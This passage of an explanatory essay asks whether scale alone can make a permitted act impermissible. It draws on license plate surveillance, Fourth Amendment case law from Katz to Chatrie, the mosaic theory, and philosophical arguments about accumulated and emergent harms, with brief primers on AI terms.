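# When a change in scale makes a permitted capability impermissible for AI

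## What does it mean for scale to change what is permitted?

Laws and customs permit many acts partly because one person can do only so much of them. Anyone may study a stranger's face in the street or send someone an unsolicited letter. Computers, and especially AI systems, can do such things millions of times within seconds, at almost no cost. Judges and scholars disagree about whether that difference alone justifies a restriction.

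Number plates are a good test case for whether scale changes what is permitted. A police officer standing at a junction may write down a passing car's plate, with the time and place, without a warrant. The question is whether a machine may do the same for every car in the country.

Automatic plate readers are already close to that machine. They are roadside cameras with software that turns the picture of a plate into text and stores it. Flock Safety, which makes most of the American ones, has over 120,000 cameras in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Ludwig (2026) writes that the company reportedly collects more than 20 billion data points a month.

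In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described one city's part of this network. Norfolk has 176 cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions and freeway ramps. They photograph nearly every vehicle that passes in one direction, day and night, and the software records the plate, make, colour and features such as roof racks. Officers can search the records by plate or description, and they get an alert when a car on a watch list goes by. Two residents sued. In four and a half months the cameras had photographed their cars about 475 and 325 times, although neither resident was a suspect and the police had never looked either of them up. The judge accepted that plate surveillance "could become too intrusive" at some point, but found that Norfolk's had not reached that point.

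If more cameras could reverse the ruling, then at some number of cameras the constitutional position changes, even though each photograph is just like the one before it.

### One word for four things

McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, define scale as the relationship between the amount of an activity and its costs and benefits. They complain that hardly anyone else defines it, and the court opinions they collect support this. In one, a database does not scale past four processors; in another, a drug maker wants a process that works for more than one-off tablets. Their main concern is whether a larger amount brings more of the same effect ("scale is more") or a new kind of effect ("scale is different"). But "amount" covers several quantities. When a machine takes over from the officer at the junction, speed, volume, unit cost and the number of people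 affected usually all change together, which is why one word is enough for all of them, but each can also change alone.

The first change is in speed, the time from the start of an act to its result. Suppose a clerk compares the officer's list with the list of stolen cars at the end of the shift. Then a program replaces the clerk and checks each plate as the officer radios it in. The number of plates, the drivers they belong to and the cost to the department all stay the same, but the police now learn about the stolen car while it is still waiting at the lights.

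Volume is the number of acts. Ten officers write down ten times as many license plates as one officer, though none of them writes faster and each plate costs the same in wages. If all ten stand along one commuter route, they record the same drivers one officer would, but the department gets ten sightings of each car instead of one.

Unit cost is the cost of doing the act once. To use invented but plausible figures, an officer who earns $40 an hour and writes down two license plates a minute records them at about 33 cents each. If a department replaced that officer with a camera that records a plate for a fraction of a cent, and set it to record the same cars at the same rate, only the bill would change. But the department could then afford to record far more whenever it liked. At the officer's unit cost, recording 20 billion plates a month would cost nearly $7 billion and occupy about a million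 officers full time, so nobody needed a law against it.

People often confuse the number of people affected with volume. Five hundred photographs of one car are nearly a record of somebody's driving, but one photograph each of 500 cars reveals hardly anything about anyone. It can also be unclear whom to count. In May 2025, officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for one woman, and the search ran through everybody's records, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). McKenna and Hartzog add that data from enough people yields patterns that others can use against people in a quite different group. For instance, someone with a long enough record of who parks outside a clinic could guess why a first-time visitor is there.

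A restriction on one of these quantities can easily leave the others unrestricted. A cap on the number of records per car would not stop a network from photographing every driver in the country once a day. A fee for each search would make searches more expensive but no slower.

### Capability and use

A system's capability is what it can do, as distinct from what people do with it. The Norfolk system works in two stages, which the court considered separately. Cameras first photograph cars and store the images, and an officer may later search the stored images for an investigation. Only the first stage had happened to the two residents, so the city argued that they had suffered no injury and could not sue. The judge disagreed and let them challenge the photographing and storing, but then ruled for the city on the merits.

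Collecting the pictures is itself an act, but the residents feared tracking, and the collection only gave the police the capability to do that. Officers could have reconstructed much of where either driver had been over the past three weeks, but they had not done so.

A rule can limit either the use of a capability or the capability itself. Requiring officers to get a warrant before they search the database limits its use but does not shrink it. Virginia has also limited the capability. After a state statute took effect in July 2025, Norfolk cut the period for which it generally keeps license plate data from 30 days to 21 and stopped sharing the data with police outside the state. Agencies can at least report how long they keep data. *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026) reports that the number of Virginia agencies reporting longer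 retention fell from 33 to seven in a year. These figures come from the agencies' own survey answers, and the state's crime commission staff could not tell from those answers whether agencies comply with every provision.

Gun records are a purer example. The technology analyst Evans notes in *AI and problems of scale* that the United States bans its firearms agency from storing gun records in a searchable database, so staff have to go through them by hand. The agency may hold the records and search them, but the ban keeps each search slow and expensive.

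### What counts as a search in American law

The legal argument over plates depends on whether the police conducted a "search" under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures." The Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't apply to a shop that films its own car park. To conduct a search, police generally need a warrant from a neutral magistrate, who must find probable cause (roughly, a fair chance that the search will turn up evidence of a crime) and set out with some precision what the officers may search. Emergencies are the best-known exception. If the police's conduct was not a search, the Amendment does not restrict it at all. The protection therefore depends on a yes-or-no question, even though scale is a matter of degree.

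Courts once decided whether the government had carried out a search by looking for a physical intrusion on someone's property. The modern test comes from a case excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States (1967)*. Federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth where Charles Katz was passing on gambling information. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass and anyone could see him in it. The Supreme Court replied that Katz had meant to shut out "the uninvited ear", not to avoid being seen, and held that the agents had carried out a search. In a separate opinion, Justice Harlan set out the two-part test that judges still use: the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. The law does not protect what someone "knowingly exposes to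 the public".

Anyone on the road can read a car's number plate. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where officers used a radio beeper to help them follow a car, the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy because the car is in plain view.

Under the third-party doctrine, a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information handed to a business. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's cheques and deposit slips at a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a subscriber dialled from a telephone in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In both cases, the justices reasoned that the customer had given the information to the company voluntarily. In *Miller*, they also said that the depositor had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone carriers'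 location records in 2018, and in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) it refused to apply it to two hours of phone location data that police had obtained from Google.

The plain-view rule does not depend on amount. An officer who notes one plate and a network that records a billion are both collecting what drivers show in public. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not with the majority's reasoning, asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade a man's reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer could tail him for just as long without doing so. One reply, which the majority took from earlier cases, is that following a suspect for any length of time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could fairly assume that nobody was doing it to them. Some judges go on to treat many lawful observations as together amounting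 to a search, a view that lawyers call the mosaic theory.

Judges disagree about whether querying a license plate database counts as a search under the Constitution. Nearly every court that considered the question before 2026 held that it does not. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a query that a deputy had run without a warrant, for no apparent reason except that the car had a California plate. The query returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, notes that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie* and that her ruling binds no other court. In November, an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, found her reasoning unpersuasive because, he said, the system gives only a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road. The Norfolk case,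 meanwhile, went to appeal, and WV MetroNews, in *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026), pointed out that the appeal judges would have guidance from *Chatrie* that the trial judge had lacked.

The Oklahoma query before Hill returned about as many records as a query in Norfolk would have. Norfolk's cameras caught each resident's car two or three times a day, and the city kept the pictures for 21 days, so a query there would have returned about forty to sixty. Something other than the number of records must explain the difference between the two rulings. Perhaps it was the spread of the sightings over several states, the fact that a deputy had actually run the search, or just *Chatrie*, which came between the rulings.

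Hill and Lewis also disagree about whether a judge should consider capability. Hill worried about a network that might grow into "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis wrote that a court "must rule on the facts as they are". On his approach, a capability that nobody has yet built or used cannot count against the police. That is sensible enough for deciding one defendant's motion, but it leaves someone else to set the limit before the network grows.

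### A few terms from AI

The software in a plate reader is a simple AI model. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the model, which means running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until its outputs improve. A plate reader's model does one job, while the large language models behind current chatbots do many. Developers train language models on text and other data split into small units called tokens, using many trillions of tokens for the most advanced systems.

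Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute does not depend on how often people run the model afterwards, and it is at most a rough sign of what the model can do.

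A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and score the results. A good score shows that the model has the ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other testers with better tools or instructions may get better results from the same model.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search or opens a file, reads the result and chooses the next step, without a person approving each one. In the plate case, agents could make the second stage take as little effort as the first. No officer had ever looked up the two Norfolk residents, partly because officers' time was limited. A department with agents could investigate every plate in the store every night.

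### The question

Suppose the law permits a kind of act, and nothing about the act changes except its scale, in one or more of the four senses. When is it justified to restrict the act for that reason alone?

This excludes acts that were already wrong when done once. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) mentions numerous reports of police officers stalking women with plate readers, and an officer who does that abuses the system with the first query. It also excludes plain errors. The R Street Institute describes Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver who spent 13 days in jail over a fatal crash because investigators found her black Dodge Durango on the Flock network, although the car did not have a scratch on it. Investigators working from a notebook could have made the same mistake, though they would have had fewer chances to.

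It also leaves out cases in which something besides scale has changed, and these are harder to spot. The phone in *Chatrie* goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, where an officer on the street could not have seen him, while Norfolk's cameras photograph only cars on public roads. A ruling about phones may therefore depend on which places the data cover as well as how much data there is, so license plate cameras are a better test of whether scale alone matters.

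The same question comes up with AI training data. McKenna and Hartzog observe that a program that gathers public web pages to train a model does what a person could do by reading and taking notes, except that hardly anyone would have spent the time and money. Evans thinks that in cases like these "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle". He offers no test for when it is, and doubts that analysis could produce one. His example is compulsory identity cards, which the British regard as an assault on liberty and the French carry without concern. He attributes the difference to culture and politics. He may be right that these will determine where people draw the line, but it would still be worth knowing whether anyone has a reason for drawing it that depends on number alone.

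## Can many harmless acts add up to a wrong?

Chief Judge Sentelle's dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010) gives a short argument that harmless acts can't add up to a wrong. Police had tracked Jones's car with a GPS device for about four weeks without a valid warrant. A panel of appeal judges held that this was an unlawful search because a month of driving reveals more than the separate trips do, and the full court voted not to rehear the case. Dissenting from that vote, Sentelle wrote that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy in any one trip, and that the "sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." He accepted that the whole might reveal more than the parts, but didn't see how that gave Jones an expectation of privacy that he had lacked on every single trip.

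Sentelle's addition is correct, so people who think the number of acts matters have to dispute his premises. They can deny that each part is worth zero, that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, or that anyone ever agreed to value the acts at zero when their number is unlimited. Each reply leads to a different argument for restricting an act because of its scale.

### Small harms that add up

The accumulation argument denies that the parts are worth zero. It has three premises:

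1. Each act does a little harm.
2. The harms from separate acts add up, even when they fall on different people.
3. Once the total exceeds the benefit of the acts, or the cost of preventing the harm, a restriction is justified.

Under the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. McKenna and Hartzog point out that if the expected loss rises with the amount of an activity, leaving out the same precaution can become negligent once the activity reaches a certain amount.

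Suppose a firm sends unsolicited email (the figures are invented). One recipient in ten reads the message and wastes six seconds, worth five cents at $30 an hour, so the expected harm (P × L) is half a cent per message. The firm could prevent this by removing uninterested people from its list, a one-time job that costs $10,000. If it emails 1,000 people, the expected harm is $5 and it can reasonably skip the job, but if it emails ten million, the expected harm is $50,000 and skipping the job is negligent. The conclusion changes at two million messages, although the next message is no more annoying than the first.

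This conclusion depends on cleaning the list costing the same at any volume. If it cost a cent a message, it would cost twice as much as the harm however many messages the firm sent, and the firm would never have to do it under the formula.

Benefits add up too. Suppose each message does a cent of good on average, because a few recipients find something they want. Then ten million messages leave people $50,000 better off after subtracting the harm, and a hundred million leave them $500,000 better off. A duty to clean the list might still make sense, but a cap on messages would do more harm than good at any volume. Accumulation supports a cap only where harm grows faster than the number of acts, or where the benefit of each additional act shrinks.

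Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at Scale*, argues that with very large internet platforms, harm grows faster than the number of users. He says American law mostly multiplies a fixed amount by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each victim of a wiretap or around $40,000 for each child monitored without parental consent. In a passage that McKenna and Hartzog quote, he argues that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as one with ten million. Part of his reason is that size brings power, particularly in AI. That seems plausible, but a legislature can't work out from it how much faster harm grows.

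Ohm also thinks we might feel more pressed to prevent a small harm to a million users out of a billion than the same harm to ten users out of 10,000, though the rate is identical. That feeling depends on adding up the harms, which not everyone will accept. In the email example, a million people lose six seconds each, or about 69 days in total, but no one person loses 69 days. Someone jailed by mistake for 69 days would have a complaint that none of the million has. The Hand formula can't capture this difference because it converts both losses into money.

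Some acts seem to do no harm at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Nefsky restates in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A thousand torturers each turn the dial of an electric shock machine up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but by the last one he is in excruciating pain. Each torturer can say, apparently truthfully, that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him. Parfit answered that an act which harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky doesn't think this is enough, because if one torturer's turn makes no difference to the pain, it is unclear why he should count as part of the group that causes it.

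Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that the case is impossible. At setting zero, the victim would say he is not in pain. If each setting felt exactly the same as the one before, he would have to give the same answer at the top setting, where he is in pain. So at least one turn must change how he feels. A torturer who doesn't know whether his turn is one of those risks causing pain.

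Kagan gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. A shopper has one chance in 25 of triggering an order, but the order is for 25 birds, so on average buying one chicken makes one more chicken suffer. On this view, each act has some expected harm, because it carries a small risk of a larger harm.

Philosophers still disagree about this. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable, for reasons Nefsky gave in an earlier reply to him, and Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences. The appeal works only if the chance and the size of the effect balance. If the butcher throws away many unsold birds and hardly adjusts his orders, a shopper's chance of triggering an order could be well below one in 25. Kagan accepts that a shopper who somehow knew his purchase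 would not affect the order would do no harm by buying.

Most of the puzzle disappears when one agent does all the acts. One torturer who turned the dial through all thousand settings could hardly defend himself by saying that no single turn mattered. Norfolk's police run all of the city's license plate cameras, so we can hold the department responsible for all the photographs without finding out which one did the damage. Parfit's problem returns when many agents each do a little, such as when hundreds of police departments each add a few cameras to a shared network. Any rule about scale then has to settle the grouping problem, which is deciding which acts to count together, by whom and over what period.

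### Effects that appear only in bulk

Sentelle also assumed that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, which is often false of information. Suppose a thief has a stolen bank card and three guesses at its four-digit PIN. His chance of getting in is 3 in 10,000. If he knows the first digit, it rises to 3 in 1,000. With two digits it is 3 in 100, with three it is 3 in 10, and with all four he is certain to get in. Revealing any one of those digits alone would have done the cardholder almost no harm.

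The emergence argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Past some amount, an activity has an effect that smaller amounts don't have.
2. The effect is harmful enough to outweigh what the activity is good for.
3. Limiting the amount is a reasonable way to prevent it.

McKenna and Hartzog describe scale in such cases as different in kind, not just greater in amount. Their model case is herd immunity. Once a large enough share of a population has had a vaccine, the disease effectively stops spreading, even though no vaccine works for everyone. They write that reaching 80 percent of the necessary vaccination level does not produce 80 percent of herd immunity, which appears only at the threshold. Below the threshold, the virus keeps circulating and has more chances to mutate, so low vaccination brings new strains as well as more cases of the old one.

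The vaccine example is less clear-cut than they suggest. In the standard textbook model, if each patient would infect four others in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once three quarters of people are immune. At 80 percent of that level, with 60 percent immune, each patient infects only 1.6 others, so the vaccine is already slowing the disease a great deal. Outbreaks die out by themselves only once immunity reaches the threshold. That is the result people most want, so a government has good reason to aim for it. But the example suggests that "more" and "different" often describe the same smooth curve, on which people care about a particular point.

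The same pattern holds for records. An analyst can compare any record with any other, so *n* records make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten records make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500, so having 100 times as many records gives 11,100 times as many possible links. A pair can reveal what neither record does alone. For example, two sightings of one car can show a trip, and two cars that keep turning up together suggest that their drivers know each other. The 475 photographs of one Norfolk resident's car make 112,575 pairs. Merging files adds pairs just as collecting more records does, even though nobody has recorded anything new. Two separate 500-record files contain a total of 249,500 pairs, and merging them raises that to 499,500.

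This answers Sentelle, because anyone who values the records one at a time leaves out whatever value the pairs have, but it doesn't justify a limit. Most pairs are worthless (two photographs of a car at the same junction on consecutive mornings reveal very little), and until recently a person had to compare them. Pairs that would help find a kidnapper also multiply as fast as pairs that would expose a love affair. The arithmetic supports Ohm's claim that harm can grow faster than the amount of an activity, but it doesn't show where to set a limit, because nothing special happens at any particular number of records.

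McKenna and Hartzog describe four ways scale can make a difference, and they say that the list is incomplete and its categories overlap. Scale can change who is affected, as when other people's parking records expose a first-time visitor to a clinic. It can create new problems. A few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but a great many would change the character of the neighbourhood. It can undermine the assumptions on which people first judged a practice. Each website that hides its "cancel" button takes a minute of a user's time, and regulators who look at one site at a time may never notice that the whole internet has become tiring to use. Scale can also change which remedies work. A right to make a company delete one's data helps when a single company holds the data, but it is almost useless when thousands do.

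They say that none of this is necessarily an argument for more regulation. A practice that does harm while it is unusual can become harmless once it is normal, because people adapt to it. For example, electric cars were at first dangerous to pedestrians who were used to listening for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. If every car were electric, people would probably stop relying on their ears, and the rule might no longer be needed.

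*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman 2022) gives perhaps the best example of emergence, because in it the number of bad decisions need not rise. A hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This is silly, but Creel and Hellman argue that it wrongs nobody, since an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Discriminating by race or breaking a promise to applicants would be wrong for other reasons.) Now suppose that many employers buy the same screening software, with the same quirk. An applicant whom the software misjudges is then shut out nearly everywhere. Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used a single provider, HireVue.

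Suppose a thousand qualified people each apply to the same twenty employers, and each employer rejects one in ten of them for no good reason. That makes 2,000 bad rejections. If the employers make these mistakes independently, the chance that all twenty reject a given person is one in 10²⁰, so practically everyone gets past at least one employer. If they all make the same mistakes, the same 100 people receive all 2,000 rejections. Adding up the rejections would miss this harm, because the total is the same in both cases.

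Creel and Hellman think the harm could remain even if the software's criteria were sensible, because shutting someone out of a whole field needs a stronger justification than that it suits employers. Breaking up a monopoly may not remove the harm either, since different programs trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. They propose keeping several models of roughly equal quality and picking one at random for each decision. Employers could then still screen as many applicants by machine as before, so limiting volume may be the wrong response even where volume creates a harm.

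A limit can also prevent benefits that appear only at large scale. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of AI training, which they call basically worthless below some massive scale because the useful patterns don't emerge in smaller amounts of text. A cap low enough to prevent this kind of harm might also prevent the benefit.

The premise that scale will produce a new effect is often a forecast. McKenna and Hartzog concede that the difference scale makes may not be clear until it appears, and they recommend precaution because by then people may depend too heavily on the technology to give it up. That worry is fair for facial recognition, but anyone can imagine a dreadful effect past some unknown amount of anything, so the argument needs to explain how scale would cause the effect. Their doorbell example does this, since a single doorbell camera that recognises faces identifies whoever comes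 to one door, while enough of them would leave hardly anyone anonymous in places visible to the public.

### Permissions that assumed a cost

The remaining argument concerns the history of a permission. Call it the argument from a lapsed assumption:

1. When the law came to permit the act, its cost kept it rare.
2. The permission depended on that.
3. The cost has since gone.

If all this is true, the old permission does not cover the act in bulk, and someone has to decide the matter afresh.

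McKenna and Hartzog describe how a company called hiQ used bots to collect public LinkedIn profiles, worked out from them which employees were likely to leave, and sold those predictions to their employers. Someone who updates her profile in the hope of a better job expects strangers to read it, but she doesn't expect her boss to learn of every change. Her profile was public, and she was protected only because no manager would bother to check every employee's page every day. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that information is safe because it is laborious to find or combine.

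Of the three arguments, only this one explains why the law might treat a machine differently from a crowd of people doing the same thing. Sentelle objected that if a month of GPS tracking is a search because of what it reveals, then so is a month of officers watching the same car, and he saw no way to distinguish them. The three D.C. Circuit judges who defended the ruling answered only that they had not decided that question. The arguments from accumulation and emergence can't distinguish them either, since the police end up with the same information both ways. But having officers watch a car for a month still costs roughly what it always did, so police have to save it for cases that matter.

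The weak point is the claim that the permission depended on the cost. Legislators rarely record their reasons for not banning something. No old law banned recording 20 billion number plates a month because nobody had thought of it, and people who had thought of it might not have objected. Some of the record supports the opposite view. Sentelle quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Knotts* that nothing in the Fourth Amendment stopped the police from "augmenting the sensory faculties bestowed upon them at birth" with technology. Police adopted cars and radios because they made the work cheaper, and if every fall in cost cancelled a permission, they would have had to ask again each time. The *Chatrie* majority observed that long surveillance used to be costly and rare, which is good evidence that ordinary people once had little to fear from it, but weaker evidence that anyone permitted it for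 that reason.

How far the cost has fallen also matters, and this varies greatly from one act to another. A legislature that reconsidered an act could still decide to permit it in any quantity. The argument only removes the defence that the act has always been legal. Anyone who wants a restriction still has to show harm through accumulation or emergence.

### Who gains from keeping an act expensive

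Restrictions that ban the cheap way of doing something but allow the expensive way mostly benefit people who can afford labour. Having an officer write down licence plates costs 33 cents a plate, or about $33,000 for 100,000 plates. If a state banned automated plate readers but let officers record plates by hand, a large city could afford that and a village could not. The same happens between private parties. An insurer with many investigators can have them read every claimant's public posts. A claimant who wants to know how often the insurer refuses claims like hers has only a laptop, so a ban on automated collection would stop her but not the insurer.

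When surveillance was expensive, police could follow only a few people, so they had to have some reason for following them, and everybody else was left alone. But expense was always a crude filter, because it did little to protect a dissident whom a government badly wanted to watch. A warrant filters better because the officer has to give a reason. So where a fall in cost has removed a real protection, it is usually better to require a reason for the act than to make the act expensive again. The American ban on a searchable database of gun records keeps searches expensive, and it slows down the trace of a murder weapon just as much as it slows down an official who is merely curious.

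## How did courts come to treat many observations as one search?

To keep government records secret, American officials argued that harmless facts can add up to something dangerous. Defendants made the same argument against the police decades later.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued over spying by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Other agencies had given the NSA the names of about 1,200 Americans. The NSA's computers scanned international messages for those names, and it sent back about 2,000 reports. The activists wanted to know whether the NSA had intercepted their messages, but the government refused to say. The judges upheld the refusal, which left the activists unable to prove their case. They reasoned that even a yes or no could reveal which circuits the agency was monitoring.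 For example, a foreign organisation that had written to several of the activists could work this out if it learned whose messages the NSA had caught and whose it had missed. Judge Robb compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which thousands of "seemingly innocuous" pieces reveal the whole.

The Supreme Court accepted the same reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had asked the CIA who worked on MKULTRA, its research programme on controlling human behaviour. They filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles people to federal records unless an exemption applies. The CIA named the 59 institutions that agreed to be identified but withheld the names of the other 21, because someone who knew the field could often guess the researchers from the institution. The justices agreed that the agency could withhold "superficially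 innocuous information" for this reason. They also told judges to defer to the agency because, unlike them, it knew "the whole picture".

That deference made the argument hard to defeat. David Pozen, then a Yale law student, said in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* (2005) that it could apply "to pretty much anything" and that opponents could hardly ever rebut it. He knew of only one FOIA case in which it had failed, a reporter's request for statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that agents need not disclose immediately. In the abstract of his *Yale Law Journal* note, which Free Government Information reposted, Pozen calls the argument "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways. Officials had only to suggest that an unknown enemy might put the pieces together. A defendant whom the police have tracked for a month has a stronger case, because the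 police have already put the pieces together.

The secrecy cases depended on how many separate facts an enemy could combine, not on how long anyone had watched or how many people were watched. Judges soon considered whether the argument could protect private people too. In 1982, according to the Justice Department, a trial court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it had dispensed to the doctor's office in Congress. The figures named no patients, but someone who knew what each drug was for might have guessed who was ill. The appeals court disagreed the next year, because the mere possibility of such guesses was not enough to justify withholding the figures.

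### Public records that are hard to find

A CBS reporter and a press group asked the FBI for Charles Medico's rap sheet, a record of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in jail. Pennsylvania's crime commission had said that criminals dominated a business he belonged to. The FBI kept rap sheets on some 24 million people, according to Middle Tennessee State University. The entries came from local police and courts, where much of the information was open to the public, so the D.C. Circuit saw little privacy left to protect.

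The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The justices wrote that a person's interest in controlling personal information "does not dissolve simply because the information may be available to the public". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, calls that passage alarming. The justices contrasted the FBI's single file with records scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country. A reporter who telephoned a courthouse in each of about 3,100 American counties, at half an hour a call, would need about nine months of full-time work to build Medico's sheet, which the FBI's computer could produce from one request. The Society of American Archivists traces the phrase "practical obscurity" to this case.

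The decision rested mainly on how easily the information could be obtained. The justices did not say that Medico's entries were too many or covered too long a period. They exempted the rap sheets of private citizens as a category, so a sheet with one arrest gets the same protection as a sheet with thirty. They also considered how long the records were kept, since the FBI held each sheet until its subject turned 80, by which time everyone else would have forgotten most of the arrests.

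The ruling, however, interpreted a statute and only stopped the public from getting the compiled file. The FBI could still compile and use it. Medico kept his privacy because the government wanted to withhold the record, so the case did not protect someone whom the government itself was watching.

### From one trip to a month

In *United States v. Knotts*, the Supreme Court had already rejected the argument that police surveillance becomes unconstitutional because technology makes it easier. Minnesota officers had hidden a beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it towards Wisconsin. When the driver tried to evade them, they stopped following him by sight and lost the signal. About an hour later, a monitoring device in a helicopter picked it up near Knotts's cabin, where police later found a drug laboratory. The beeper had tracked a single journey, but Knotts complained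 that a ruling for the police would let them keep "any citizen of this country" under surveillance around the clock without a judge knowing. Justice Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever came about, there would be "time enough then" to consider whether different principles applied. He more firmly rejected the complaint that beepers made the police better at their job: "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality".

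It was unclear which question Rehnquist had postponed. Around-the-clock surveillance of any citizen could mean watching one person for a long time or being able to watch everybody. In 2007, Judge Richard Posner upheld GPS tracking of a single suspect's car and took the open question to be about mass surveillance. On that reading, the number of people watched matters, and if police tracked only the defendant, he has no complaint, however long they tracked him.

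The D.C. Circuit took the other reading in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the appeal in which Antoine Jones challenged 28 days of GPS tracking. *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2010) sets out the panel's two reasons why Jones's movements could be private even though he drove in public. First, Jones had not actually exposed his month of driving, since the chance that anyone would observe all of it was "effectively nil". Second, exposing each trip did not expose the whole month, because the whole reveals more than its parts. The judges gave the example of a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop that sells baby supplies. A stranger who saw only one visit would learn little about her.

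To support the second step, the panel quoted a line that the Supreme Court had used in *Sims* to justify the CIA's secrecy: what seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". The panel used the mosaic theory to restrict the police, 32 years after the same court had used it to stop activists from learning whether the NSA had spied on them.

This was a new way to decide whether police had conducted a search. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the older method the sequential approach, in which a court examines each step of an investigation separately. If an officer in a flat moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, the court asks separately whether moving the stereo was a search and whether writing down the number was. If neither step was a search, there was no search. Kerr thinks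 courts should keep the sequential approach because the new one, which he named the mosaic theory on the day of the *Maynard* ruling, would be very hard to administer. But Brazeal, in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020), points out that courts had long combined police actions when deciding whether officers had seized a person.

The panel in *Maynard* objected to how long police had tracked one man, not to GPS as such. Other federal judges were unconvinced. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment* (2010) notes that all three federal appeals courts to consider GPS tracking before then had held that it was not a search. In *United States v. Cuevas-Perez* (2011), another appeals court reached the same result for a device that reported a car's position every four minutes for 60 hours. The device reported about 900 positions, many more than the plate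 sightings that troubled Judge Hill in Oklahoma, but over less than three days.

### Two ways to count in *Jones*

The Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had searched, but five justices, led by Scalia, decided the case on property grounds. They held that physically attaching a device to a car to get information was enough to make it a search. Judge Kavanaugh, who joined Sentelle's dissent, had already raised this possibility. The majority did not need to address scale, because the device would have been just as much of an intrusion on its first day. Gray and Citron, in *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), call the ruling a "landmark non-decision".

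Two separate opinions had more influence on later cases. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought the property rule missed the point. He said that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. People could therefore reasonably expect police not to do it in most cases. He accepted short-term monitoring but said the line was "surely crossed before the 4-week mark".

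Alito's rule depends on how long the tracking lasts, which matters because tracking has become cheap. He left open whether four weeks of tracking would also be a search in an investigation of an extraordinary offence, presumably because people expect police to spend more on those. Oddly, then, collecting the same 28 days of data could violate a suspected drug dealer's privacy but not a suspected terrorist's. Scalia complained that nobody had explained why four weeks was surely too long.

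Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately. She was concerned that a record of someone's movements could reveal their politics, religion and sex life to the government. A single visit can reveal some of this, so she thought even short-term monitoring needed attention. Alito had argued that the high cost of surveillance shaped what people expected, while Sotomayor worried that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police abuse, which she called "limited police resources and community hostility". Those checks would be lost even if the tracking was brief.

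Between them, Sotomayor's and Alito's opinions had five votes for considering movements together, but they differed on what to count. A police department could largely avoid the problem under Alito's approach by switching the device off early, while Sotomayor's would still require it to ask what the device might reveal before then.

### Records that existed before the investigation

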